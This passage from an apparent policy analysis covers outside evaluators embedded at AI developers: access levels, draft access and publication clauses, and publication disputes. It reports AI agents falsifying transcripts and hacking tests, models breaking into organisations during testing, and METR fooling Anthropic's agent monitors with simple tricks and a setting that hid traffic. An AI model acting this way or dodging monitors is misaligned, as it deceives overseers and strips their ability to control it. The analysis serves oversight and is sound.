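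Someone testing a released model through an API could not have learned any of this, because they would not have had the transcripts, the scoring program or the sandbox. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic escaped monitoring, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the hacking tests.

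The investigation was seriously limited because the investigators could not query the main model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Server records would have been especially useful, since the agents had falsified some of the transcripts. The AI agents that did the analysis were often unreliable, and *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) notes that the investigators acknowledged the method's biases. The percentages above are therefore estimates.

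METR had carried out a smaller trial at Anthropic in March, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues call the first of its kind. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The monitors missed all the work that agents passed to subordinate agents, and simple tricks fooled the monitors even when METR had warned them of the attack. Changing a single setting could also disguise the source of an agent's traffic, so that it was no longer monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed the problem with subordinate agents within a day of hearing about it.

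The trial is better evidence for access than the OpenAI investigation in one respect, because METR found these flaws before they caused a known incident. But it covered only one system, at a company that volunteered. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing, and METR is now investigating those incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

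### The September pledges

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei promised outside reviewers desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk-assessment staff. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the offer. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Later in September, President Trump presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord signalled that no regulation was coming for now. The companies promised to monitor what their systems could do and whether they followed human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's, because a company could keep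 it by sending documents to an auditor who never visited its offices.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI described them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. It calls the programme a first phase and may still expand it, but nobody can hold it to the pledge, which has no legal force.

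Anthropic chose Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, and the next section discusses whether such an evaluator is independent enough.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

"Employee-level access" needs a definition before a legislature can require it. In January 2026 Charnock and Tlaie, two of the authors of the GovAI paper, had published with others a taxonomy of access for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time. It then defines three levels:

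- **Level 1:** black-box access, with minimal information.
- **Level 2:** grey-box access, which reveals some of the model's internal numbers (such as the probability it gives each possible next word), with substantial information.
- **Level 3:** white-box access, with comprehensive information.

Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measures how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions. AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A review can rank high on the access scale but low on this one. For example, a reviewer who had a model's weights for four days could give little assurance about how the company behaves during the rest of the year.

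Even Level 3 gives less access than an employee has, because it covers only a model under test. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add access to the company's live systems, staff and records.

The paper recommends giving reviewers access to live systems, staff and records, because each source is a check on the other two. On live systems, reviewers can send test traffic through the real monitoring and see whether anyone responds, though these tests can set off false alarms or disrupt other work. If a developer built a copy for reviewers instead, they would have trouble verifying that it matched the original, which changes constantly. Staff know things nobody has written down, and reviewers can compare their accounts with the official one. But employees may censor themselves when a reviewer is present or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Records show how safeguards performed in past incidents,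 but lawyers can take a long time to prepare them.

Access during training also matters, because a model may show a worrying tendency halfway through and hide it by the end. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, whose rate of remarking that it might be under test rose from 2% of cases to more than 20% during one phase of training. Apollo Research wants outsiders to be able to examine saved versions of the model, the tasks it trained on, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs.

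### Seven choices for a review

The GovAI paper sets out seven choices that a developer and its reviewers must make. Its recommendations are for voluntary agreements, but a legislature would face most of the same choices.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; whether models behave as intended; other areas | At least the first three |
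| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, at the level of staff who do comparable work |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to review | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| Terms | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
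| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where to take serious concerns | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board, or government | The senior employee, then the board; government as the practice matures |

Continuous presence is the most demanding recommendation. The argument for it is that developers change their models, permissions and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. A fixed visit may also end just as something interesting turns up, as METR's would have if OpenAI had held it to two days. But continuous review takes more staff, and reviewers who work beside the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them. The paper suggests that colleagues based elsewhere should periodically check the embedded team's findings.

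Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and the federal bank regulator keeps examiners at national banks with assets over $500 billion. US slaughterhouses cannot legally operate without a federal inspector present. These inspectors are public officials who apply settled rules, unlike the private reviewers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices, who are still working out their methods.

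Unannounced visits are common in food and drug inspection, but the paper gives only weak support for using them at AI developers. A developer has to arrange laptops, background checks and supervision for reviewers, and some evidence is hard to fake at short notice anyway. A law could provide most of the benefit of surprise visits by having reviewers cleared in advance and letting them choose which system to examine each day.

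Nobody has tried all of this. The two METR projects mostly concerned monitoring and agent behaviour. Charnock, Williams and colleagues know of no trial in which outsiders tested a developer's internal security controls.

### Open-ended access or a list of claims

Two designs differ on how much of a company a reviewer should be free to explore. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. The letter calls for reviewers to have the same access as a company's "own highly privileged employees", including systems, data, tools, offices and candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. The letter also asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.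 Its other conditions mostly concern editorial control, payment and retaliation, which are part of the dispute over publication.

The letter shows broad agreement among evaluators, but it is not independent support for the GovAI paper, since two of that paper's authors signed it. Many signatories also lead organisations that could win this work.

Apollo starts from specific claims that a developer should be able to support. In its pilot at OpenAI, a team of six will spend four months on four of them:

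1. Training did not reward the model for subversion, which means working covertly against its developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo gets code, data and training results relevant to the claims it is assessing, and can question saved versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can only suggest names.

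With a list of claims, everyone knows when the work is finished, and readers learn whether the evidence supports a statement they can understand. A reviewer with open-ended access could spend months collecting interesting observations without reaching a conclusion. A court can also use the list to judge a refusal of access.

Its weakness is that people can't list problems they haven't thought of. The third claim would have covered the agents' behaviour in July, but OpenAI missed that behaviour because the monitors were not running on those tests. A reviewer could still confirm the fourth claim by showing that the monitors work well wherever they are switched on. METR found similar gaps at Anthropic by exploring the live system.

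A statute could give reviewers the same access as employees and require them, at a minimum, to reach a conclusion on each claim under review. Reviewers could also follow evidence beyond those claims. Apollo may not object, since it calls the OpenAI pilot a first step towards broader access.

### How much access an audit needs

All these designs assume that more access produces better audits, and experiments by Goyal and colleagues test part of that assumption. For each level of access ℓ, number of queries n and size p of the neural network that acted as auditor (the probe), they recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). Combinations with equal scores form a curve. If the curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If it runs parallel to an axis, adding more of the resource on that axis does not improve the score.

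In the fairness experiment, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|. The accuracy of this estimate depends heavily on the number of queries. If the classifier says yes about half the time and an auditor splits n random queries equally between the groups, the gap between the two sample averages has a typical error of about 1/√n. That is 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100, and looking inside the model does not reduce this sampling error. Deeper access reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

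In the experiment on lying, the score was the probability that the probe would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On average across four language models:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A reviewer with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. However, a probe that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and on some of the new kinds, more access or more data lowered its score.

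The method requires a researcher who knows the right answers and can grade the probes, which a real reviewer usually cannot do. The charts also use the best of 64 runs, so each combination looks better than an auditor with one attempt should expect, although a cleverer method might beat them all. Most importantly for a law, "access" in these experiments means access to layers of a model. The experiments did not test logs, documents or interviews, so they provide little evidence on whether a reviewer should work on site.

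They do suggest that an access clause should cover computing power and the number of queries. METR's $400,000 bill shows how much this can cost. A developer that opened its systems but limited reviewers to a few hundred queries a day could obey an access law and still make the review useless.

### A draft access clause

The wording below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It would apply to the large developers that the scale test covers.

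> **1. Parity.** A developer shall give a reviewer the same access as its senior employees who assess catastrophic risk, research the alignment of models, or monitor and secure AI agents inside the company.
>
> **2. Minimum access.** Whatever access those employees have, a reviewer may:
> (a) query and test any model, including unreleased models and saved versions, with safeguards on or off;
> (b) inspect the code, settings and logs of the systems that monitor and restrict agents;
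> (c) inspect training tasks, rewards and the results of internal tests;
> (d) read incident reports, risk assessments, and board minutes about them; and
> (e) use as much computing power as a comparable internal team would have for the same work.
>
> **3. Interviews.** A reviewer may privately interview any employee or contractor with relevant knowledge within five working days of asking.
>
> **4. Duration.** Access is continuous. No individual may review the same developer for more than three years in a row.
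>
> **5. Response.** Within two working days of a request, the developer shall either grant it or give written reasons for refusing and offer a substitute. It may refuse only if it does not have the material, the material is a customer's private data, or access would create a specific security risk that the reviewer's security rules cannot control.
>
> **6. Remedy.** A reviewer may appeal to an independent examiner, who shall decide within five working days. If the developer does not comply within two more working days, the reviewer or the regulator may ask a court to order access. The court may impose a daily penalty of up to 0.01% of the developer's annual revenue or annual spending on AI, whichever is larger.
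>
> **7. Incidents.** After a serious incident, the developer shall preserve all related records. It shall respond to requests within 24 hours, and the examiner shall decide appeals within two working days.

The FRONTIER Act's clause on verifiers covers records, staff and systems that are "reasonably necessary". This draft differs mainly by specifying the level of access and setting a timetable for disputes.

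If reviewers were entitled only to the same access as a company's own risk staff, the company could limit what reviewers see by restricting those staff or employing hardly any. The second paragraph prevents this by setting a minimum. Developers would probably object most to testing with safeguards off, but reviewers need it to tell whether a model is safe in itself or only because a filter is working.

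Unlike OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, the interview paragraph lets the reviewer choose whom to interview. A developer might reasonably object that one engineer could spend weeks in interviews. A limit on hours per employee would address this better than letting the company choose who is interviewed.

An ordinary dispute could take nine working days, counting the response, the appeal and the deadline for complying. That is longer than METR's whole investigation at OpenAI, which is why incidents need a faster timetable. The penalty uses spending as well as revenue because of companies like the hypothetical mixed developer, which has $200 million in revenue but spends $2 billion on AI. A penalty based on revenue alone would be $20,000 a day, which the company might simply pay, while one based on spending would be $200,000 a day. The large closed developer would pay up to $1.2 million, close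 to the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million.

Under this draft, METR could have questioned the main model and checked the transcripts against server logs. It still could not have recovered activity that OpenAI's systems never saved, because the duty to preserve records begins only after an incident. Fixing that would take a separate rule about what developers must log.

### Leaks and theft

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for a taskforce on secure access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite it for the danger that an attacker who gained a reviewer's access could steal a model's weights, remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. This is partly an argument for bringing reviewers into the company's office, where they can use a company laptop in a locked room, because remote testing usually means sending login details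 over the internet.

Other inspectors work this way. The European Central Bank's teams get a lockable office and read-only access to a bank's systems. In patent cases, experts read source code on a secured computer and leave without a copy. Requiring a check on anything reviewers take out would protect files well.

It protects knowledge less well. A reviewer might overhear how engineers solved a hard problem and join a competitor a year later. Some US bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their job before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and a similar rule could apply to reviewers who want to join a developer's competitors. The rule would make reviewers harder to recruit. But the developer's own engineers may be free to join a competitor at once, so reviewers bound by the rule could be a smaller risk than the engineers.

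A developer's lawyers will also worry that plaintiffs could demand a reviewer's notes in a lawsuit. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach in this way. The statute could require reviewers to tell the developer about any such demand and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. It should not shield the notes from every demand, because people harmed in an incident may need them as evidence.

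### Too few evaluators

Few organisations can do this work. Apollo is sending six people to one company to examine four claims. Sending a team of that size to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, and sending a separate team for each of three risk areas would take 108. These reviewers would have to understand model training or computer security well enough to question the developers' own specialists, and the developers can usually pay such people more.

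A law could start with the largest developers and one or two areas, and then expand. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary measure where continuous ones are not yet possible, but warn that periodic reviews give less assurance. With steady demand, more people should also train for the work, as they have in accounting, though that takes years. AI agents would help with the volume by doing more of the reading, but judging from METR's experience, people will have to check much of what the agents produce.

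As Accenture's appointment shows, large consultancies could fill posts faster because they have thousands of consultants, but they often sell other services to the same clients.

### Access that produces no usable evidence

Some specialists doubt that evaluators know how to use the access they are asking for. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about anything beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-wrote the GovAI paper, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, and called the situation "a mess".

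Chen and colleagues, a Princeton group working with researchers from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and the Brookings think tank, also argue that an agent's success or failure in the laboratory may not predict how it performs when working with other agents or with people. Reviewers also have to read everything an agent did, since it may have taken a shortcut to the right answer, and the tools for reading at that scale need testing too.

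This is the most serious technical objection to employee-level access, and the Goyal experiments support it, because their lie detectors did badly on unfamiliar lies. It applies most to predictions about how a model will behave, and much less to questions of fact about the company, such as whether a monitor was running or who approved a test. METR's most useful findings at Anthropic were about such facts, and they depended more on access than on a new science of evaluation.

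A statute can reduce the risk of empty reports by requiring reviewers to state the claim they examined, the evidence for and against it, and what they could not check. Readers could then at least see when a conclusion is only an opinion. OpenAI says that the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim behind the test.

### Inspection without a warrant

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. It can apply even when the reviewer is not a government official. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, so it would probably treat compulsory AI reviews the same way. Voluntary reviews do not raise this problem, because the company has consented.

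*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) held that federal workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant to enter the non-public parts of a business if the owner refuses them entry. The agency does not have to suspect a violation and can get a warrant by showing that it chose the site under a neutral plan. The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries if the inspections serve a substantial government interest, would not work if a warrant were required, and are governed by a law that limits inspectors' discretion. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards) and refused to add hotels. AI development has a much shorter history of regulation than any of the four, so a drafter should not rely on this exception.

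*Patel* also shows how to write a law that does not need it. The court objected that a hotel owner who refused to show the police the guest register could be punished before anyone neutral had reviewed the demand. Under the draft clause, an examiner reviews each refusal, and only a court can impose a penalty. The examiner should be someone independent of the regulator, such as an administrative judge, and reviewers should never be allowed to force their way in.

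Keeping a reviewer on site continuously raises a separate problem under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. A permanent desk for a private reviewer is a larger intrusion. The court made an exception for health and safety inspections that the government imposes as a reasonable condition of a licence or similar benefit. That exception helps explain why resident inspectors are legally secure in banks and nuclear plants, which cannot operate without permission, but AI developers need no licence to train a model.

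A legislature that did not want to create one could make access a condition of federal contracts, though a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government. It could pay the developer for the space, which would be cheap compared with the rest of the review. Or it could have reviewers work mainly from a secure government office with a direct connection to the developer's systems, and visit the developer only for interviews and tests that must happen on site. That would weaken the property claim, but reviewers would lose some of the informal contact that makes working inside a company useful.

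## October and November 2026: the dispute over what reviewers may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised that embedded evaluators would control their own findings. On 13 October, Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that the companies had since sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

### The September promises and the October talks

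Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI also published principles for outside assessments, under which a developer and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. Under the same principles, assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, while the developer may protect sensitive information. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said who would decide what counts as sensitive.

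The two sources said that as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control. They feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. One source said the talks covered having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, although only one person described this.

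Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

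The replies contradict less of the account than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied wanting approval of the whole text, but almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a broad right to redact could have much the same effect as approval. Reuters also saw a model evaluation contract that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such terms are normal between companies, but the public is supposed to rely on these evaluations.

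Earlier reviews had stricter terms. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had tested under a confidentiality agreement. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their August report on the Hugging Face breach in response to OpenAI's comments, but told Reuters that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried that developers might be deterred from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement in drafting and redacting. Removing that worry would take a right of access as well as a right to publish, so that reviewers no longer needed an invitation.

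### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it would pay for this work directly because it was important and urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources". The fee is not public. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but that is a spending plan, not the fee for the evaluation.

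Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. In their September open letter, the evaluators asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. A critical report might cost it more in lost sales than it earns from the evaluation. But Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small evaluator that depended on one developer.

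Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. He and Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it will pay Faculty, do other business with Faculty's parent company and approve Faculty's reports.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

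CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

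OpenAI disputed this characterisation. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, was committed to embedding them, and considered close work with independent safety organisations a core part of its safety work. According to thezvi, all three employees had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule on confidential information by telling an evaluator something useful. The public evidence does not show what the three shared, or whether OpenAI would have treated another breach of the same rule the same way. An investigator would need the company's access logs, policies and earlier disciplinary decisions to find out.

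### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use but were very uncertain about that share, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

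According to METR's summary of its terms, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal.

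The terms did protect METR's unwelcome conclusion about a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. METR compared the report's public and private versions and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Boston 25 News reported the finding in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the month.

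METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times and that it was not confident in this conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. Readers, including outside experts, therefore cannot check METR's reasoning for one of the conclusions that most needed a second opinion.

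Some weak evidence remained in the published version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. When a developer removes the best evidence, readers can give the remaining figures more attention than they deserve.

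### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November gave its assessors different rights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors have described some of the terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account. Transluce's staff were to start six weeks of work in early December, examining whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee,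 an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that executives have not resolved.

The ban on publishing results about internal models removes much of the public benefit of embedding, because only someone inside can test those models, while outsiders can already test released ones to some extent. The committee can act on what it reads, but it belongs to the organisation under review. Transluce can at least report what access it requested and whether OpenAI refused.

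Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work as an essential part of the agreement.

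Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined. The rule guards against publishing a mistaken remark, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an employee's account reaches the public when no other evidence exists.

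If someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule may make employees hesitate to speak. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

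| Review | What the developer may remove | What the reviewer may disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the whole post | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Any non-public information, but not the overall conclusions on risk | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
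| Apollo at OpenAI, four-month pilot | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six-week pilot | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

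Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the table supports the point. Different tasks may justify different access, but they do not obviously justify different rules on publication. Such differences make reports harder to compare and could allow a developer to offer the worst terms for the most awkward questions.

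### A draft publication clause

The illustrative clause below would replace these agreements with one set of terms for every developer the law covers. It uses the independent examiner from the draft access clause, and its time limits are invented.

> The reviewer decides the methods, conclusions and wording of its report, and no contract may give the developer approval over them. The reviewer shall send the full draft to the developer and the regulator on the same day. The developer then has ten working days to identify factual errors. The reviewer decides whether to make a correction, and shall publish the developer's reply on request. Within the same ten days, the developer may ask for the removal of a passage only if publishing it would (a) reveal a trade secret in enough detail to benefit a competitor, (b) give specific help to someone trying to attack a system or cause mass harm, or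 (c) reveal personal data or a customer's private data. The developer shall give reasons and propose replacement wording. The published report shall still state whether a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was and whether the developer has fixed it. A redaction that protects an unfixed flaw ends when the developer fixes the flaw or after 90 days, unless the examiner extends it. The report shall mark each redaction, give the ground for it and say whether any conclusion depends on the missing material. The reviewer has two working days to accept a request or refer it to the examiner, who shall decide within ten working days. The developer must prove that a ground applies. Either side may appeal to a court within five working days. Meanwhile, the reviewer may publish everything not in dispute. The regulator shall keep the full text confidential but may use it to investigate any developer.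 Publication under this procedure is not a breach of contract or a misuse of trade secrets. A developer may not punish anyone for answering a reviewer's questions or directing a reviewer to relevant evidence. If it dismisses such a person within a year, it must prove that it would have done so anyway.

The first two paragraphs give the developer a chance to correct errors without giving it a veto. An opinion article in Financial Express makes the same distinction and adds that a dispute over wording should not keep a finding from being published. Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, especially about systems they have known for only a few weeks. Anthropic used the risk of such errors to justify approving new firms' reports, but a published reply addresses that risk and restricts reviewers' independence less.

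Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, also recommend that the reviewer keep editorial control and that the developer have only a narrowly defined right to redact. They want the developer to publish its own follow-up report, stating which recommendations it will adopt and how it plans to do so. A law could easily add that duty, because it requires the company to explain its response without changing the reviewer's text.

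A closed list of grounds for withholding text excludes embarrassment, legal liability and a falling share price. Developers would probably try to describe such harms as trade secrets. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's November announcement, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such a lawsuit has reason to fear that a reviewer's report could be used against it in court. The examiner would therefore have to ask what a competitor could do with a passage, instead of accepting the developer's claim that it is confidential.

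The examiner may also lean towards secrecy. People would blame an examiner who released something that helped an attacker, but might never know about a warning the examiner wrongly suppressed. Requiring the developer to prove its case helps somewhat, and publishing the number of requests the examiner grants would also help. If the examiner misses the deadline, the report should omit the passage and say that a decision is pending, because publication can't be undone.

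The regulator receives the full draft, so it can act on a danger even if the public version leaves out the details, and it can check whether a developer has claimed the same ground too often. The timing of delivery follows the FRONTIER Act's rule for verifiers' reports.

#### Protection for employees

US law leaves gaps in protection for staff who disclose information to outside reviewers. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. A private reviewer is neither, and having a weak monitor may not break any law. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly when they go to public authorities or to people inside the company with power to act.

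The seventh paragraph covers conversations with reviewers but does not permit an employee to copy files to a personal device or send them to a newspaper. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals, the company could still defend itself by proving it had enforced the same rule against others in similar cases. If the employee had only answered a reviewer's question, the company could not rely on a policy that forbade the answer.

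The clause would also let reviewers publish an employee's unconfirmed statement if they labelled it as unconfirmed, gave the developer a chance to reply and protected the employee's identity. In a small team, colleagues may still be able to guess who spoke, so reviewers should look for a record that proves the same point whenever they can.

### A finding that is also a trade secret

Suppose reviewers study the monitor that watches a company's internal agents. They plant 200 harmful actions in the work of an older model, and the monitor catches 184, or 92%. When they repeat the test on a new model, the monitor catches 62, or 31%. A secret training method caused the drop. It cut the cost of training by 40%, but it also makes the model write much shorter notes while it reasons, and the monitor can no longer follow them.

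The reviewers send a draft that explains the method, the saving and the fall in detection. It goes through the procedure as follows:

1. **Day 0.** The company and the regulator receive the full draft. The regulator can immediately ask whether the new model is still running without adequate monitoring.
2. **Day 8.** The company shows that 12 of the 200 actions in the second test never ran because of a technical fault. The reviewers correct the result to 62 of 188, or 33%.
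3. **Day 10.** The company asks for the removal of the whole passage as a trade secret. It proposes the sentence "Monitoring of some internal models needs improvement."
4. **Day 12.** The reviewers agree to omit the recipe and the 40% saving, since readers do not need either to understand the danger. They refuse to omit the detection rates or the cause, and refer the dispute to the examiner.
5. **Day 22.** The examiner allows the detection rates, because a competitor could not use them to copy the method. The examiner also allows the reviewers to say that a change in training made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, but not that it worked by shortening the notes.
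6. **Day 27.** The time for an appeal ends, and the reviewers publish the disputed passage. They had published the rest of the report on day 12.

According to the published passage, the monitor caught 33% of planted harmful actions, down from 92% before the change. The passage marks the missing method as a trade secret and states that the conclusion about detection does not depend on it. Readers cannot check the explanation of the cause, which does depend on that method.

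A rival could still guess from the passage that the company has changed how its models reason, and might investigate similar methods. The examiner accepts this smaller loss because other developers and their staff need to know that a change in training can disable a monitor. The regulator can privately ask other developers whether they have made similar changes, though it has to word the question to avoid revealing the method.

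The company might also argue that the low detection rate would help an attacker who had broken into its systems. The third paragraph would allow it to withhold the exact figure for up to 90 days while it repaired the monitor, but the report would still have to include the finding that the monitor had failed badly. That compromise leaves some risk, because an attacker could learn where to look from even a general statement.

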